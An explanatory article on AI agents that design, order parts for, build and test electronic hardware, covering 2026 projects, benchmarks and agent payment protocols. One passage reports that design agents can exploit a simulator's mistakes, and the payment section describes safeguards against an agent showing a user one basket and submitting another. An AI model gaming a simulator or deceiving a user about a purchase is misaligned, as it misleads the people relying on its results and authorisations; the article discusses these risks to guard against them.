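# AI agents that order parts, direct people and improve physical hardware

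## What a closed hardware loop is, and who does each step

A closed hardware loop is a cycle of design, purchase, build, test and redesign in which measurements of the real object determine the next design. Engineers have long developed products this way, by making a prototype, measuring where it falls short and changing the drawings. In 2026 several companies and university groups gave parts of the cycle to AI agents. These agents draw circuit boards and cases, choose components and write the software that runs on the device. In one university laboratory, an agent also operated the machines that built and tested a board. No known system completes all five steps without people, so any description of such a system should distinguish the steps the agent did from those people did. Much of the evidence comes from the companies that develop the models.

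### Agents and tool calls

An agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling software tools and reading the results. The model itself only produces text, so it calls a tool by writing the name of a program and its input values in a fixed format. Software around the model runs the program and adds the output to the text that the model processes next. For example, an agent that has drawn a circuit board might call a program that checks the spacing of the copper tracks. If the program returns the positions of two tracks that are too close together, the agent can make another call to move one of them, then run the check again. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) similarly describes research agents as splitting a goal into subtasks, selecting and running tools, inspecting the intermediate outputs and altering the plan.

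What an agent can do in the physical world depends on which machines and people its tools connect it to. Fortune (2026) reported on MHS, a standard that lets any language model send commands such as "read" to laboratory and factory equipment. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models and created MHS, says that companies can connect a machine this way in hours or minutes, compared with weeks or months for a custom connection. An agent can also operate a machine through the control program that people use. *JARVIS* (Zhou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that makes circuit boards on a laboratory bench and runs a printer through its ordinary application, as a person would. Email and chat are also tools, which an agent can use to send a message to a workshop and receive the reply as text.

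### Where a design assistant stops

A design assistant produces a drawing or a set of files and leaves the rest to an engineer. Anthropic's earlier work with Diode Computers, a US company that designs and manufactures circuit boards, was of this kind. Anthropic's *Making Claude a better electrical engineer* concerns reference designs, which are example circuits for engineers to adapt. According to Anthropic's *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (2026), one of the early training tasks was to read a chip's data sheet and work out which other parts the chip needs to run. Zhou and colleagues find that the language-model tools for electronics they review also stop at simulation or board layout, and people build and measure the board.

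Some of these tools do revise their own work. AnalogCoder, a language-model system for analog circuits, does so using feedback from circuit simulation. The results of such a loop are limited by the simulator's accuracy. In *RoboBuilder*, a study in which agents design small robots, Nehme, Nam and colleagues (2026) argue that agents gain by exploiting a simulator's mistakes if nobody has compared it with real tests. They also point out that a software test runs in seconds and gives an exact result, while somebody has to build a machine before anyone can test it.

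A hardware loop is closed when real measurements shape the next design, regardless of who does the work. For example, the loop is closed if a technician solders a board, measures it and types the readings into a chat window, and the agent changes the design because of those readings. Zhou and colleagues use the term more strictly, for systems that choose the next experiment or design from measured results without a person. The wider sense suits the projects of 2026 better, because most of them relied on people for the physical steps. It also lets readers judge whether real measurements shaped the next design separately from how much of the work the agent did.

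### The five steps, for a temperature logger

A greenhouse temperature logger is a harmless device that can show what each step involves. It is small, runs on a battery and records the temperature every ten minutes for a year. Its printed circuit board (PCB) holds the electronic components and connects them with copper tracks. The components include a temperature sensor, a memory chip, a coin cell and a microcontroller, which is a small computer on a single chip. A 3D-printed case protects the board. The logger also needs firmware, the software stored in a device to run its hardware.

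Design starts from a request in plain words, such as a wish to know how cold the greenhouse gets at night. The agent first turns the request into requirements with numbers. A common coin cell holds about 220 milliampere-hours and a year has 8,760 hours, so the logger may draw on average no more than 220 ÷ 8,760 = 0.025 milliamperes. Every component has to fit within that budget. What comes out is a set of files:

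- a schematic, which shows how the components connect;
- a board layout, which fixes the position of every part and track;
- a 3D model of the case;
- the firmware;
- the bill of materials, which lists every part the device needs, with part numbers and quantities.

A careful designer adds a test plan that lists what to measure and which readings count as a pass. All of this is text or data, so an agent can do the whole step in software. A human engineer can also do the whole step or take over any one file.

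The purchase step starts with the bill of materials, the board files, a budget and a delivery address, and ends with the delivery of chips and a battery holder from a distributor and bare boards from a board factory. An agent can compare stock and prices, and it can place the order if someone has given it an account and a means of payment. People and machines at the suppliers then make, pack and ship the goods. There are fewer examples of agents that buy than of agents that design, and an early one comes from outside hardware. In a 2025 trial at Anthropic's San Francisco office, a Claude agent ran a small shop and ordered its stock from suppliers. It could order only through a support team, which relayed all its email and also refilled the vending machine by hand, according to Babel's *Розробник AI доручив автономному агенту Клавдію торгувати напоями в офісі*.

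The build starts with the parts, the bare board, the case model and a set of instructions, and ends with an assembled logger with its firmware loaded. A hired person can solder the parts by following written steps. A contract manufacturer, a company that makes or assembles products from a customer's design files, can assemble one board or thousands. Machines can also do much of the work. A pick-and-place machine sets the components on the board, a heater melts the solder and a 3D printer makes the case. The agent cannot handle the board, so it only writes the instructions for the person or the program for the machine, and answers questions when something does not fit.

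Testing takes the finished logger and a test plan and produces readings, photographs or video. A person can measure the logger's current draw with a multimeter and check its temperature readings against a reference thermometer. If the instrument is connected to a computer, an agent can start the measurement and read the result directly. A logger that draws 0.06 milliamperes on average would drain its battery in about 3,700 hours, or five months, and would fail its battery-life requirement even if it recorded the temperature correctly.

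Redesign uses those readings and the old files to produce changed files and a reason for the change. An agent can do this step entirely in software, as with the original design, but it first has to find the cause of the problem. The firmware may leave the sensor switched on between readings, a component may draw more current than the designer assumed, or the person who soldered the board may have made a mistake. One more measurement, with the sensor disconnected, would help to separate these explanations. The cause also determines how much of the loop has to be repeated. New firmware takes a few minutes to load onto the same logger, while a different component may require a new board, a new order and another wait for delivery.

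### From robot scientists to whole devices

Automated experimentation is older than language models. Early programs for scientific discovery, such as DENDRAL at Stanford University in the 1960s and 1970s, worked out molecular structures from existing measurements. King dates the first direct control of laboratory equipment by an AI system to work by Jan Żytkow and colleagues in 1990. Once a program controlled an instrument, it could choose its next observation to decide between competing hypotheses.

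The robot scientist Adam, which King and colleagues described in papers of 2004 and 2009, completed the full loop in yeast genetics. Adam represented competing hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran those experiments with laboratory robots and updated the probability of each hypothesis from the data. Its successor Eve, described in a 2015 paper, screened chemical compounds for early drug discovery and used the results of each round to choose the next. King regards Eve as the ancestor of the self-driving laboratory, in which software chooses experiments and robots carry them out. His view calls for some caution because he is writing about his own machines.

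Language models were first used in laboratories for chemistry. Coscientist, from 2023, combined language models with web and documentation search, code execution and automated equipment, and it designed and performed chemical tasks. ChemCrow, for which King cites a 2024 paper, connected a language model to specialist chemistry tools. With these systems, a chemist could state a goal in ordinary language and let the agent plan the procedure. By the stricter standard of Zhou and colleagues, however, Coscientist only partly closed the loop and ChemCrow did not close it.

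Making devices demands more of an agent than making chemical samples. Zhou and colleagues observe that most self-driving laboratories keep the same steps and change only the quantities. A new circuit changes the pattern to print, the solder paste to dispense, the parts to place, the way the test equipment makes contact with the board and the test itself, so the agent has to write new machine programs for each version. According to Zhou and colleagues, even Self-Building Labs, a project in which an agent sets up its own chemistry laboratory, produces samples rather than devices.

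In four 2026 projects, agents went beyond single design tasks and produced working objects. The RoboBuilder team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had agents design robots that cross obstacles. The JARVIS agent at the University of Georgia made a circuit board that filters mains hum out of an electrical signal. OpenAI's *Accelerating engineering for the physical world*, published on 3 November, describes a voice-controlled device for using the company's programming agent Codex, designed with its GPT-6 Astra model. On 9 November, Anthropic presented a speakerphone, a voice-assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet, all designed by its model Claude Fable 5.2.

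### Who did what in 2026

The two company projects divided the work in similar ways. For each of Anthropic's devices, Claude received a short description of the product and its main requirements. Diode's staff then added brief prompts, such as to tidy the schematic or to continue, according to Diario TI's *Claude pasa del código al hardware*. Diode assembled the boards and ran the firmware under Claude's direction. According to menow.fr's *Claude a conçu trois appareils électroniques*, Claude had no connection to the fabrication machines or measuring instruments, so Diode's engineers carried out every physical action. Diode is a commercial partner of Anthropic, and no independent group has repeated the exercise.

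At OpenAI, two employees guided the iterations and checked the results but did not edit the files, according to Innovation Post's *Dal disegno al pezzo*. A contract manufacturer made the prototypes. Before that, the files went through several rounds of revision because the model had not consistently allowed for the limits of manufacturing and assembly, Diario TI's *OpenAI usó GPT-6 Astra para diseñar un dispositivo de hardware* reports. Redesign in a closed loop requires measurements of the finished object, so these earlier revisions do not count.

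JARVIS meets that requirement, and RoboBuilder does too if video counts as measurement. In RoboBuilder, people built the robots by hand and filmed them, the agents analysed the video and changed the failed designs, and people built the new versions. In JARVIS, a person stated the need and agreed to the agent's plan, and the agent then ran the machines and instruments itself. It used the measured data to draw the next board and rehearsed the build in a digital twin, a computer model kept in sync with a particular real workspace or machine.

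Purchase is the step with the least evidence. Claude and Astra both chose components, and Claude chose ones available from US distributors, but choosing parts is not evidence of ordering or paying for them. The two university projects started with parts already at hand.

| Project | Design | Purchase | Build | Test | Redesign from the real object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three devices, Anthropic with Diode | Agent, with short prompts from people | Agent listed the parts; who ordered them is unclear | Diode's engineers | Diode's engineers, partly under the agent's direction | No circuit changes, by Anthropic's account |
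| Codex voice interface, OpenAI | Agent, with two employees guiding and checking | Agent chose the components; who ordered them is unclear | Contract manufacturer | Unclear | Unclear; the reported revisions came before the prototypes |
| RoboBuilder, Nehme and colleagues | Agents | None; agents chose from a fixed stock | Researchers, by hand | Researchers ran and filmed the robots | Agents, from video; researchers rebuilt the robots |
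| JARVIS, Zhou and colleagues | Agent; a person stated the need and agreed to the plan | Outside the agent's four stages | Agent, through a robot arm, a board printer and a pick-and-place machine | Agent, through a real-time simulator and an oscilloscope | Agent drew the next board and rehearsed its build in the digital twin |

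## Turning a request into files a factory can use

Agents did most of the design work in the two company projects of 2026. A designer normally writes the requirements first, then draws the schematic, picks components, lays out the board, shapes the case, writes the firmware and exports the files for the factory. The designer often goes back a stage when something does not fit. The factory makes whatever the files describe, so a mistake that nobody catches on screen ends up in the board or case. Some of these mistakes appear only after months of use.

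### Written requirements

In Anthropic's test of 9 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 started from one short prompt for each of the three devices. According to Diario TI, the speakerphone prompt was for a disc that plugs into a computer by USB-C, with microphones, a loudspeaker, Bluetooth and an antenna built into the board. Claude wrote the detailed specification. Diode's Ur Rehman says that in the company's commercial work, staff record their early discussions with a customer and a model drafts a structured specification from the recordings. OpenAI also left this stage to a model. Infobae credits GPT-6 with the functional requirements and Astra with the technical design, while Diario TI credits GPT-6 Astra with both.

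A short prompt leaves the model to choose most of the numbers, and it may omit requirements the person did not think to mention. In *Eurorack wavetable polysynth designed by Claude Fable 5.2*, Svensson (2026) asked the model for a synthesizer module that fits a standard rack. The prompt named the musical functions, a display, a target width of about six centimetres and parts that a manufacturer could obtain, but it did not mention room for fingers. The finished module worked, but its knobs are so close together that Svensson calls the ergonomics terrible.

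If a user asks how cold a greenhouse gets at night without mentioning condensation, an agent could design a temperature logger that meets its targets for battery life and accuracy, passes every planned test and corrodes in its first winter. Later checks rarely catch such omissions because the test plan comes from the same requirements.

### Schematic and components

Most chips in a schematic need supporting parts, such as resistors, capacitors and inductors, to run. Anthropic says a typical chip needs up to a dozen, and a designer may have to work out the wiring from hundreds of pages of documentation. When Anthropic and Diode trained Claude models on this task in 2025, the models commonly overlooked details in the data sheet, misread pictures of example circuits and misused Zener, Diode's programming language for schematics.

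Zener represents a circuit as code similar to Python, so a language model can already write much of the syntax. Diode's software then converts the code into a project for KiCad, a widely used program for designing boards. This approach addresses the shortage of circuit-board data and the limited support for connecting models to existing design tools, which *Surveying GenAI-based Automation in Printed Circuit Board Design and Test* (Pearce, 2026) identifies as obstacles for the whole field.

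Several different circuits can be correct for the same chip, which makes automatic grading difficult. Anthropic and Diode therefore wrote tests for what a circuit must provide. For example, a test might require at least 22 microfarads of capacitance between power and ground, and accept any combination of capacitors that provides it. In blind comparisons, Diode's engineers preferred Claude Sonnet 4.5's circuits to Sonnet 4's in 82% of cases and to an Opus 4 model's in 60%. These preferences do not establish that any of the circuits would work.

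Simulation gives firmer evidence. When Claude proposes a filter or a power supply, Diode's tools run it in SPICE, a circuit simulator, and return figures such as gain and bandwidth. Claude can then revise the circuit until the figures meet the specification. Other checks trace the power supply lines and look for unconnected pins. Ur Rehman writes that Diode's engineers still sign off on every design.

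If an error gets past these checks, the layout will reproduce it, because a layout program makes the connections shown in the schematic. A technician can sometimes repair the finished board by cutting a track and soldering on a wire. Otherwise the project needs a new board. The first test of the board can also miss some errors. A coin cell starts at about 3 volts and falls towards 2 volts as it empties, so a logger whose sensor needs 2.7 volts would work on the bench but stop long before the end of the year.

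Choosing components means finding parts that have the right electrical values, are in stock and fit the board. Manufacturers often sell the same chip in several packages, each with its own part number and footprint (the pattern of copper pads it is soldered to), so one wrong suffix in the bill of materials can mean ordering a chip that does not fit. Documentation can also leave out dimensions the designer needs. Svensson measured the parts when they arrived, before ordering the boards, and the measurements led to a small revision of the layout.

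### Board layout

To lay out a board, the designer places every component and then routes the copper tracks between them. Tracks on the same layer cannot cross, so a poor placement can make the last few connections impossible. According to Anthropic, the models it tested with Diode a little over a year before the November test could not reliably lay out a board. They put supporting parts too far from their chips or turned connectors the wrong way, and they seldom went back to correct a placement that could not work. Over the year, Diode used such models to produce many boards that were 95% complete but useless.

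A missing track usually shows up as soon as someone switches the board on, but parts placed too far apart cause subtler faults. A chip draws current in short bursts, which a small capacitor beside its power pin supplies. If the capacitor is several centimetres away, the current arrives too slowly and the voltage at the chip dips. The board may start normally and then reset at random when the chip is busy, which a technician could easily mistake for a firmware fault.

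Fable 5.2 first routed the most delicate connections, which carry fast signals, high currents or noise-sensitive signals. On the speakerphone, it moved signals to different pins on two chips so the tracks under the touch controls could run on a single layer without crossing. On the voice-assistant hub, it erased and redrew the connections dozens of times before it found an arrangement that worked. One connector had 100 pins, and KiCad's routing tool needed guidance track by track. Claude spent about half an hour writing its own routing program, which then placed each long track in about a second.

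Anthropic measures this progress with PCB Gym, an internal Diode test that removes the layout from existing boards and asks a model to place the components and route the connections again. Fable 5.2 scored 69%, against 25% for Fable 5. The comparison leaves out Fable 5.1, the version immediately before Fable 5.2, so it is unclear how much of the gain came with Fable 5.2. The score covers only the layout stage because PCB Gym starts from a finished schematic.

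Quilter, a company that sells AI software for board layout, divided the work at the same point in a much larger project. SlashGear's *This AI Designed An 843-Part Computer* describes Project Speedrun, a Linux computer with 843 components on two boards. A human engineer drew the schematic, selected the components and set the electrical, physical and manufacturing limits. Quilter's software then placed the parts and routed the tracks. Engineers spent 38.5 hours cleaning up the layout, without major rerouting, and Quilter says the computer started on the first attempt.

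Quilter compares those 38.5 hours with the 428 hours quoted for a similar project without AI, which would be a saving of about 91%. The 428 hours are an estimate, though, and nobody laid out the same computer by hand as a control. The case is good evidence that software can do most of the layout for a complex board once engineers have settled everything else, but it doesn't show whether software can handle requirements, schematics or component choice, where mistakes are harder to see on the board.

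OpenAI made a similar claim for a general language model when it released GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI's video shows Astra laying out a board in KiCad from a given schematic. Quilter's *Can LLMs Design PCBs?* (2026) notes that the 15-second clip condenses a run of 2 minutes and 54 seconds. Quilter competes with OpenAI here, but a finished layout on screen is still weak evidence that the board works. *EDA Bench*, a set of 35 tasks based on public hardware projects, tests whether an agent's KiCad project has the required electrical behaviour, on the premise that a project can be valid and look plausible without it.

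### Case and firmware

The case has to hold the board, line up with its connectors and leave room for assembly. Claude designed the cases of Anthropic's three devices for 3D printing. While checking the speakerphone, it found that the board could not drop straight into the case because the mute switch would hit the wall. It added an assembly instruction to insert the board at about 25 degrees. That is adequate for a prototype, though the designer of a mass-produced version might prefer to change the case.

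Some faults in a case affect how the electronics perform. In the voice-assistant hub, sound reached the microphones through ducts 25 millimetres long. A duct with a microphone at its closed end resonates at roughly the speed of sound divided by four times its length, which is 343 ÷ (4 × 0.025) = 3,430 hertz. This is within the range of the human voice, so the microphones would have exaggerated part of every spoken sentence. Claude calculated this resonance and proposed a wedge-shaped case with ducts of about 10 millimetres, which raised it to about 8.9 kilohertz. Without the calculation, nobody might have noticed the fault until they heard a recording from the finished hub.

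Firmware depends on the circuit in a similar way. If the designer moves a signal to another pin, as Claude did on the speakerphone, the firmware has to use the new pin. Code that still uses the old pin may compile without errors but fail to read a button. This mistake is easy to fix but can take time to find, because a bad solder joint or a wrong connection in the schematic could also stop the button from working.

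### Manufacturing files and tolerances

A board factory needs a drawing of each copper layer and a list of holes to drill. For assembly it also needs the bill of materials and a file with the position and rotation of every component. If a rotation is wrong, every board in the batch can have that part on backwards. Design programs can check the files against a factory's limits, such as the narrowest track it can make, but they also produce many harmless warnings. In Anthropic's test, Claude ran the checks on manufacturing and part availability and separated the real problems from the warnings it could ignore. Anthropic says each board was ready to manufacture in less than a day, and that Diode made all three from Claude's files without a round of adjustments.

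OpenAI's device, a side project for two employees, had more trouble at this stage. Astra sometimes overlooked manufacturing details such as tolerances. It based the device's appearance on OpenAI's recent work with the hardware maker Work Louder and on games and toys, then designed the case, its internal supports, the board and the software. The design took less than a week, and a contract manufacturer delivered a small batch of prototypes in less than a month.

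A tolerance is how far a part may deviate from a stated dimension or value and still be accepted. Deviations add up when parts are assembled. Suppose the edge of a board may be off by 0.2 millimetres, a connector on it by 0.1 and the opening in the case by 0.3. In the worst case, the connector misses the centre of its opening by 0.6 millimetres. If the designer left a gap of only 0.4 millimetres on each side, some finished units will jam even though everything fits in the computer model. The designer can widen the gap or pay for more precise parts, but either choice requires knowing how precisely the factory can make them.

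Accounts of OpenAI's revisions differ. Diario TI reports that the design needed several rounds before manufacture, whereas 凤凰网's *OpenAI用GPT-6 Astra一周从零设计出可对话Codex的硬件设备* (2026) says the device would still need those rounds to be ready for production. Infobae says OpenAI's engineers made the revisions, adapting the digital files to the factory's demands. OpenAI wanted to test whether a model could design a device without direct human edits. If engineers changed the files themselves, the manufacturing stage did not meet that condition.

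The two tests do not show that Claude is better than Astra at designing for manufacture, because the devices were different and so were the factories' relationships with the models. Diode had worked with Claude on board design since 2025 and made the boards itself, while OpenAI sent its files to a contract manufacturer. Anthropic's claim also covers only the circuitry and the making of the boards, and a device with a correct circuit can still need changes to its case or firmware.

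OpenAI presents the device as one example of how its models help engineers design, simulate and build physical products. In its other examples, engineers make the final check. At the motor-racing team Chip Ganassi Racing, an AI model turns 3D scans of existing parts into editable 3D models and manufacturing drawings, and the team's engineers check that these are accurate and that a workshop could make the part. OpenAI also says that its hardware teams used 23 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) in October as in February, but cautions that productivity did not rise in proportion.

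### What the Anthropic prototypes have not shown

According to Anthropic, the speakerphone still worked after weeks of use, and the other two devices remained in good condition. All three are prototypes that Claude did not design for mass production. They had not undergone full electrical validation, thermal tests, antenna tuning or certification, and Anthropic does not know how well they will work over a long period.

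Each missing test covers faults that a short trial can miss. A speakerphone may run well on a cool desk but overheat in a closed room in summer. Its antenna is part of the board, and the nearby copper and plastic affect how well it transmits, so Bluetooth may work at one metre and fail at eight. Electrical validation would check whether supply voltages and signals stay within their limits, including when the load changes. Certification, which can add further delay, checks that the device meets the rules for products on sale. menow.fr reasonably concludes that the test showed whether the files described a buildable device and whether the one built worked, but not whether a company could sell it or make many copies reliably.

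Another reason for caution is the commercial tie between the two firms, which Anthropic discloses in its post. Diode helped train earlier Claude models, developed PCB Gym, gave Claude the follow-up prompts, and built and tested the prototypes. Its engineers therefore know unusually well how to work with Claude, and the company benefits if the result looks good. The three boards still worked, but a customer with another factory and no history with Claude might need more prompts or revisions.

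### Benchmark scores

Benchmarks allow more systematic comparisons than single devices, but developers with an interest in the results run several of them. *Can AI Now Design PCBs That Just Work?* (Posch, 2026) discusses EEBench, which tests agents on a wider range of electrical engineering tasks than layout alone. The developers of Atopile, a code-based board-design tool intended largely for agents, run EEBench. GPT-6 Astra scored 69.3%, plus or minus 10 percentage points, which was roughly level with Claude Opus 5, and it was cheaper and faster. Astra's score isn't comparable with Fable 5.2's nearly identical score on PCB Gym, because the tasks are different.

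BenchCAD covers the mechanical side by measuring how well a model can reconstruct 3D parts and assemblies from drawings and images. The current versions also include circuit boards. Researchers at the University of Virginia and the University of California, San Diego published the original in May 2026. OpenAI reports that on version 2.0, GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.594 at its highest reasoning setting and a newer, unnamed internal model averaged 0.875. Anthropic reports 83.5% for Fable 5.2 on version 2.1, almost double the score of Fable 5.1.

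These numbers don't support a single ranking with OpenAI's internal model first, Fable 5.2 second and Astra third, because a benchmark score depends on the tasks and the scoring rule as well as the model. If a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, and the next version of the benchmark removes 20 of the tasks it failed because their drawings contained errors, the same model scores 60 out of 80, or 75%, without having improved. Other changes could lower its score. The reported results for versions 2.0 and 2.1 have no model in common, so we can't use them to estimate the size of this effect.

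Comparisons within one version are safer, and in these, both companies' newer models did much better than their older ones. But the comparisons still concern reconstruction, where somebody has already decided on the correct shape, so a model could score well on BenchCAD and still design a case that nobody can assemble. OpenAI's device failed to meet a different kind of requirement, such as what a particular manufacturer could make and how a worker would put the parts together.

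Posch's broader objection is that a quick prototype is far from a finished product. A hobbyist may accept a board that works once on the bench, but most commercial boards have to work in unusual conditions, and several independent engineers check them before a company commits to a production run. If this checking takes as long as before, an agent that saves days on the first version may shorten the whole project by a much smaller proportion.

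### Attempts by individual users

Individual users have no stake in a developer's announcement, so their projects are a useful comparison. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Fable 5 progetta una PCB* describes a Reddit user, a6m–zero, who used Fable 5 to design a small board for a microcontroller and an e-ink display. The user decided not to edit or check the board personally, so the model had to solve every problem before production. Earlier attempts with Claude Opus 4.5 and later models had failed. Fable 5 finished the board, but it needed much back and forth and repeatedly chose the wrong components.

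The finished board worked, running software that Claude Opus 5 wrote. Five assembled copies cost €130, and using the model cost about €390. TecnoAndroid argues that only someone who understands electronics could have completed the project, because a person has to recognise when the model is choosing the wrong part. If so, the user's expertise may have contributed more than the rule against personal checks suggests.

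Svensson's synthesizer comes closer to an independent trial of Anthropic's claim, since it used Fable 5.2 and an ordinary board factory. Claude spent about 30 minutes on the design, including the software and some pictures of the module. Svensson had previously needed several evenings for simpler boards. The project cost about $200. The module worked when Svensson first powered it up with Claude's software, apart from a resistor Svensson had burnt out earlier with a wrongly set multimeter.

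The result supports Anthropic's claim for simple boards. Svensson points out, however, that the project was not especially advanced. A ready-made computer module, the Daisy Seed3, contained most of the difficult circuitry, and Claude's board mainly supplied it with power and connected it to the controls and audio sockets. Claude did not have to lay out a processor and its memory, which Quilter's software did for Project Speedrun. Anthropic says it plans to study whether Claude can design denser, faster and more complex boards and learn from measurements of the finished devices.

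## Ordering parts and fabrication

An agent that has finished the temperature logger's files still needs to buy the sensor, coin cell and board. This usually takes several orders, because most chip distributors do not make circuit boards and a board factory may not stock every chip. An agent can use software to look up most of what it needs, but people often have to step in when a supplier requires a new account or a payment, or has a question about the files. The agents known to have spent real money on stock ran shops and a café, and several of their mistakes would also spoil an order for electronic parts.

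### An order for the temperature logger

The agent starts by checking distributors for each part in the bill of materials. Large distributors such as DigiKey and Mouser have APIs that return the stock and price for a part number, but somebody has to register for access first. Smaller sellers often have only a web shop, which an agent can operate through a browser, though less reliably.

Buying each part at its lowest price does not always give the lowest total. Suppose one distributor sells all the logger's parts for $9, and buying each part where it is cheapest would cost $7 but require two distributors. If each charges $8 for delivery, the single order costs $17 and the split order costs $23. Sometimes the buyer has to split the order. The parts Claude found for Svensson's synthesizer came from four vendors, because the rotary encoder, the screen and the computer module needed separate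 orders.

The factory makes the bare board to order, so its price depends on the design. Most factories have a web form where the buyer uploads the files, chooses the thickness and quantity, and sees a price within seconds. Some also offer approved customers a software interface. Svensson uploaded the synthesizer's files to the factory JLCPCB by hand, and the boards arrived about a week later. JLCPCB's minimum order is five boards, which accounted for much of the project's cost. Diode Computers offers to combine these purchases. A customer submits a description or a KiCad project, and the company quotes a price instantly, sources every part and assembles the board.

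A factory may give an instant quote and later reject the files. If a hole is too close to the edge of the board, an engineer may stop the order and email the customer. An agent with access to the mailbox can reply, but a confident wrong answer would restart production with the fault still in the design. Some suppliers also check who the customer is before they ship.

| Step | What an agent can do in software | What may still need a person |
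|---|---|---|
| Read the bill of materials | Everything | Nothing |
| Find stock and prices | Query large distributors, browse smaller web shops | Registering for access |
| Replace a missing part | Search catalogues and read data sheets | Accepting a change to the requirements |
| Get a quote for the boards | Fill in the upload form, or use an interface if the factory has approved the customer | Answering the factory's questions |
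| Pay | Use a stored card or a payment scheme | Opening the account, confirming the card payment |
| Track delivery | Query the carrier | Customs papers, receiving the parcel |

### Replacing a missing part

If the logger's temperature sensor is out of stock, the agent has to find another that does the same job in the same circuit. A distributor's catalogue can list sensors with the same accuracy and package, but the agent still has to compare their data sheets because sensors in identical packages may have their pins in a different order. The substitute also has to keep working as the coin cell's voltage falls and communicate in a way the firmware supports.

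A substitute can meet all these conditions and still break one of the logger's requirements. Suppose the other components use 0.010 milliamperes of the logger's 0.025 milliampere budget, which leaves 0.015 for the sensor. A substitute sensor that draws 0.018 milliamperes would bring the total to 0.028, and the 220 milliampere-hour cell would last 220 ÷ 0.028 = 7,857 hours, about five weeks short of a year. To catch this, the agent has to check the substitute against the original requirements as well as against the part it replaces.

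The agent should confirm that every part is in stock before it orders the boards, and buy the scarce parts first. Once the factory has made the boards, the agent can no longer adapt the layout to a sensor with different pins.

Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run businesses, put an agent called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of the first week. Fresh tomatoes were spoiling too quickly, so Mona ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes as a substitute, which solved the storage problem but were wrong for fresh sandwiches. Mona also ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, which is like buying a chip that the workshop has no equipment to solder. The baristas noticed both errors at once. A technician would notice a sensor that did not fit the board just as quickly, but might miss one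 that used slightly too much current.

### How an agent pays

The simplest way to let an agent pay is to give it a card. The agent can then spend up to the card's limit at any shop that accepts it, even on the wrong part. Newer payment schemes try to restrict each purchase with a spending mandate, a checkable record of what the agent may buy, from whom and up to what amount.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), which OpenAI developed with the payment company Stripe, lets an agent pay with a restricted token. According to Zinc, which sells an ordering service for agents, a merchant provides four functions that let an agent create, update, complete or cancel a checkout. Under ACP's *Delegated Payment Spec*, the buyer saves a card in ChatGPT, and OpenAI sends the card details and a spending allowance to the merchant's payment provider. The provider returns a token that works for one purchase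 within that allowance. OpenAI passes the token to the merchant, which uses it to take the payment, so the agent never handles the card number.

In this scheme, the AI platform requests a token and signs the request with a secret key. *Agentic Commerce Protocol*, the documentation of the payment provider Checkout.com, also requires the platform to supply the card details, spending limits, billing address and fraud-risk signals. The merchant can therefore rely on the token's limits, but it depends largely on the platform for proof that the buyer wanted these particular goods.

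Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds signatures that trace back to the user. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides the authority to buy into a checkout mandate, which covers the goods, and a payment mandate, which covers the money. If the user is present, they see the final basket and sign both mandates. They have to sign on a screen that no language model controls, because a model could otherwise show them one basket and submit another.

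If the user is away, the agent needs permission in advance. Suppose it is to order the logger's chips overnight. The user first signs two open mandates that contain limits. Eco, a payments company, gives allowed merchants and acceptable items as examples of limits on the checkout side. The open mandates also contain the agent's public key, so that another program cannot use them. The purchase then goes through these steps:

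1. The agent fills a basket, and the distributor returns a signed description of it.
2. The agent signs two closed mandates for exactly this basket. Each contains a hash, a short code computed from the basket's description that changes if anyone alters the description.
3. The company that holds the user's card details checks the payment against the user's limits and releases a payment credential.
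4. The distributor checks that the hash matches the basket it offered and that the basket obeys the user's limits.
5. The distributor's payment processor checks that the credential belongs to this basket and takes the payment.

AP2 treats the agent as a possible attacker, so it requires ordinary code to make these checks. It also bars an agent from presenting a second open mandate unless the agent has received a rejection for the first, so that one permission cannot be used to pay for several baskets. An order split between two distributors and a board factory would seem to need a separate mandate for each seller, so a user who wanted to spend at most $60 in total would have to divide that sum in advance.

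These checks can confirm that the user authorised a purchase within certain limits, but not that the part suits the circuit. A mandate for "temperature sensors under $5" would allow the agent to buy a sensor that needs more voltage than an ageing coin cell supplies. A stricter mandate could name one part number, but then the agent would have to ask the user again whenever that part was out of stock.

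The card networks Mastercard and Visa introduced their own schemes in 2025, called Agent Pay and Intelligent Commerce. Both replace the card number with a token that an agent can use under the cardholder's control. PayPal joined Agent Pay in October 2025, according to the *Executive Summary* of an online collection of research on agent payments. The same summary lists both networks among the backers of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which Google and Shopify presented in January 2026 to connect shops' product data with checkout. UCP can carry AP2's mandates. According to its documentation, the checkout mandate protects the business and the payment mandate protects the funds.

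These payment protocols do not settle who bears the loss from a wrong charge. Under ACP, the merchant remains the seller of record, and OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* leaves the merchant and its payment provider to process the charge like any other. A buyer who disputes it would therefore start with the merchant's refund rules and the card issuer's usual procedure. AP2's signed mandates and receipts can serve as evidence of what the user approved, but the current version does not cover dispute resolution. According to *Protocol Deep Dive*, from the same research collection, an earlier version included an illustrative liability table that separated wrong choices the user had approved from those the user had not. A buyer of a custom board may have little chance of a refund if the factory followed the submitted files.

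Merchants' adoption of these schemes still lags behind the specifications. Eco reports that OpenAI retired Instant Checkout, the ChatGPT feature that introduced ACP, in March 2026, after only about a dozen Shopify merchants had adopted it. The protocol continued, with a stable version dated 17 April 2026 and support from PayPal and Stripe. The payment company Adyen requires an agent platform to pass a security review and meet the strictest level of the card industry's security standard. These accounts name Etsy, Walmart and several clothing brands among the sellers, but no chip distributor or board factory, so an agent buying parts for the logger would probably have to use an ordinary card or a company account.

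### Project Vend

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs tested a Claude agent by having it run an office shop with real suppliers and customers. People placed orders and stocked the shelves for the agent. Anthropic's *Project Vend* covers the first phase, when Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month in spring 2025. Under its instructions, which Willison's *Project Vend* reproduces in part, the agent had to make a profit by buying popular products from wholesalers, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

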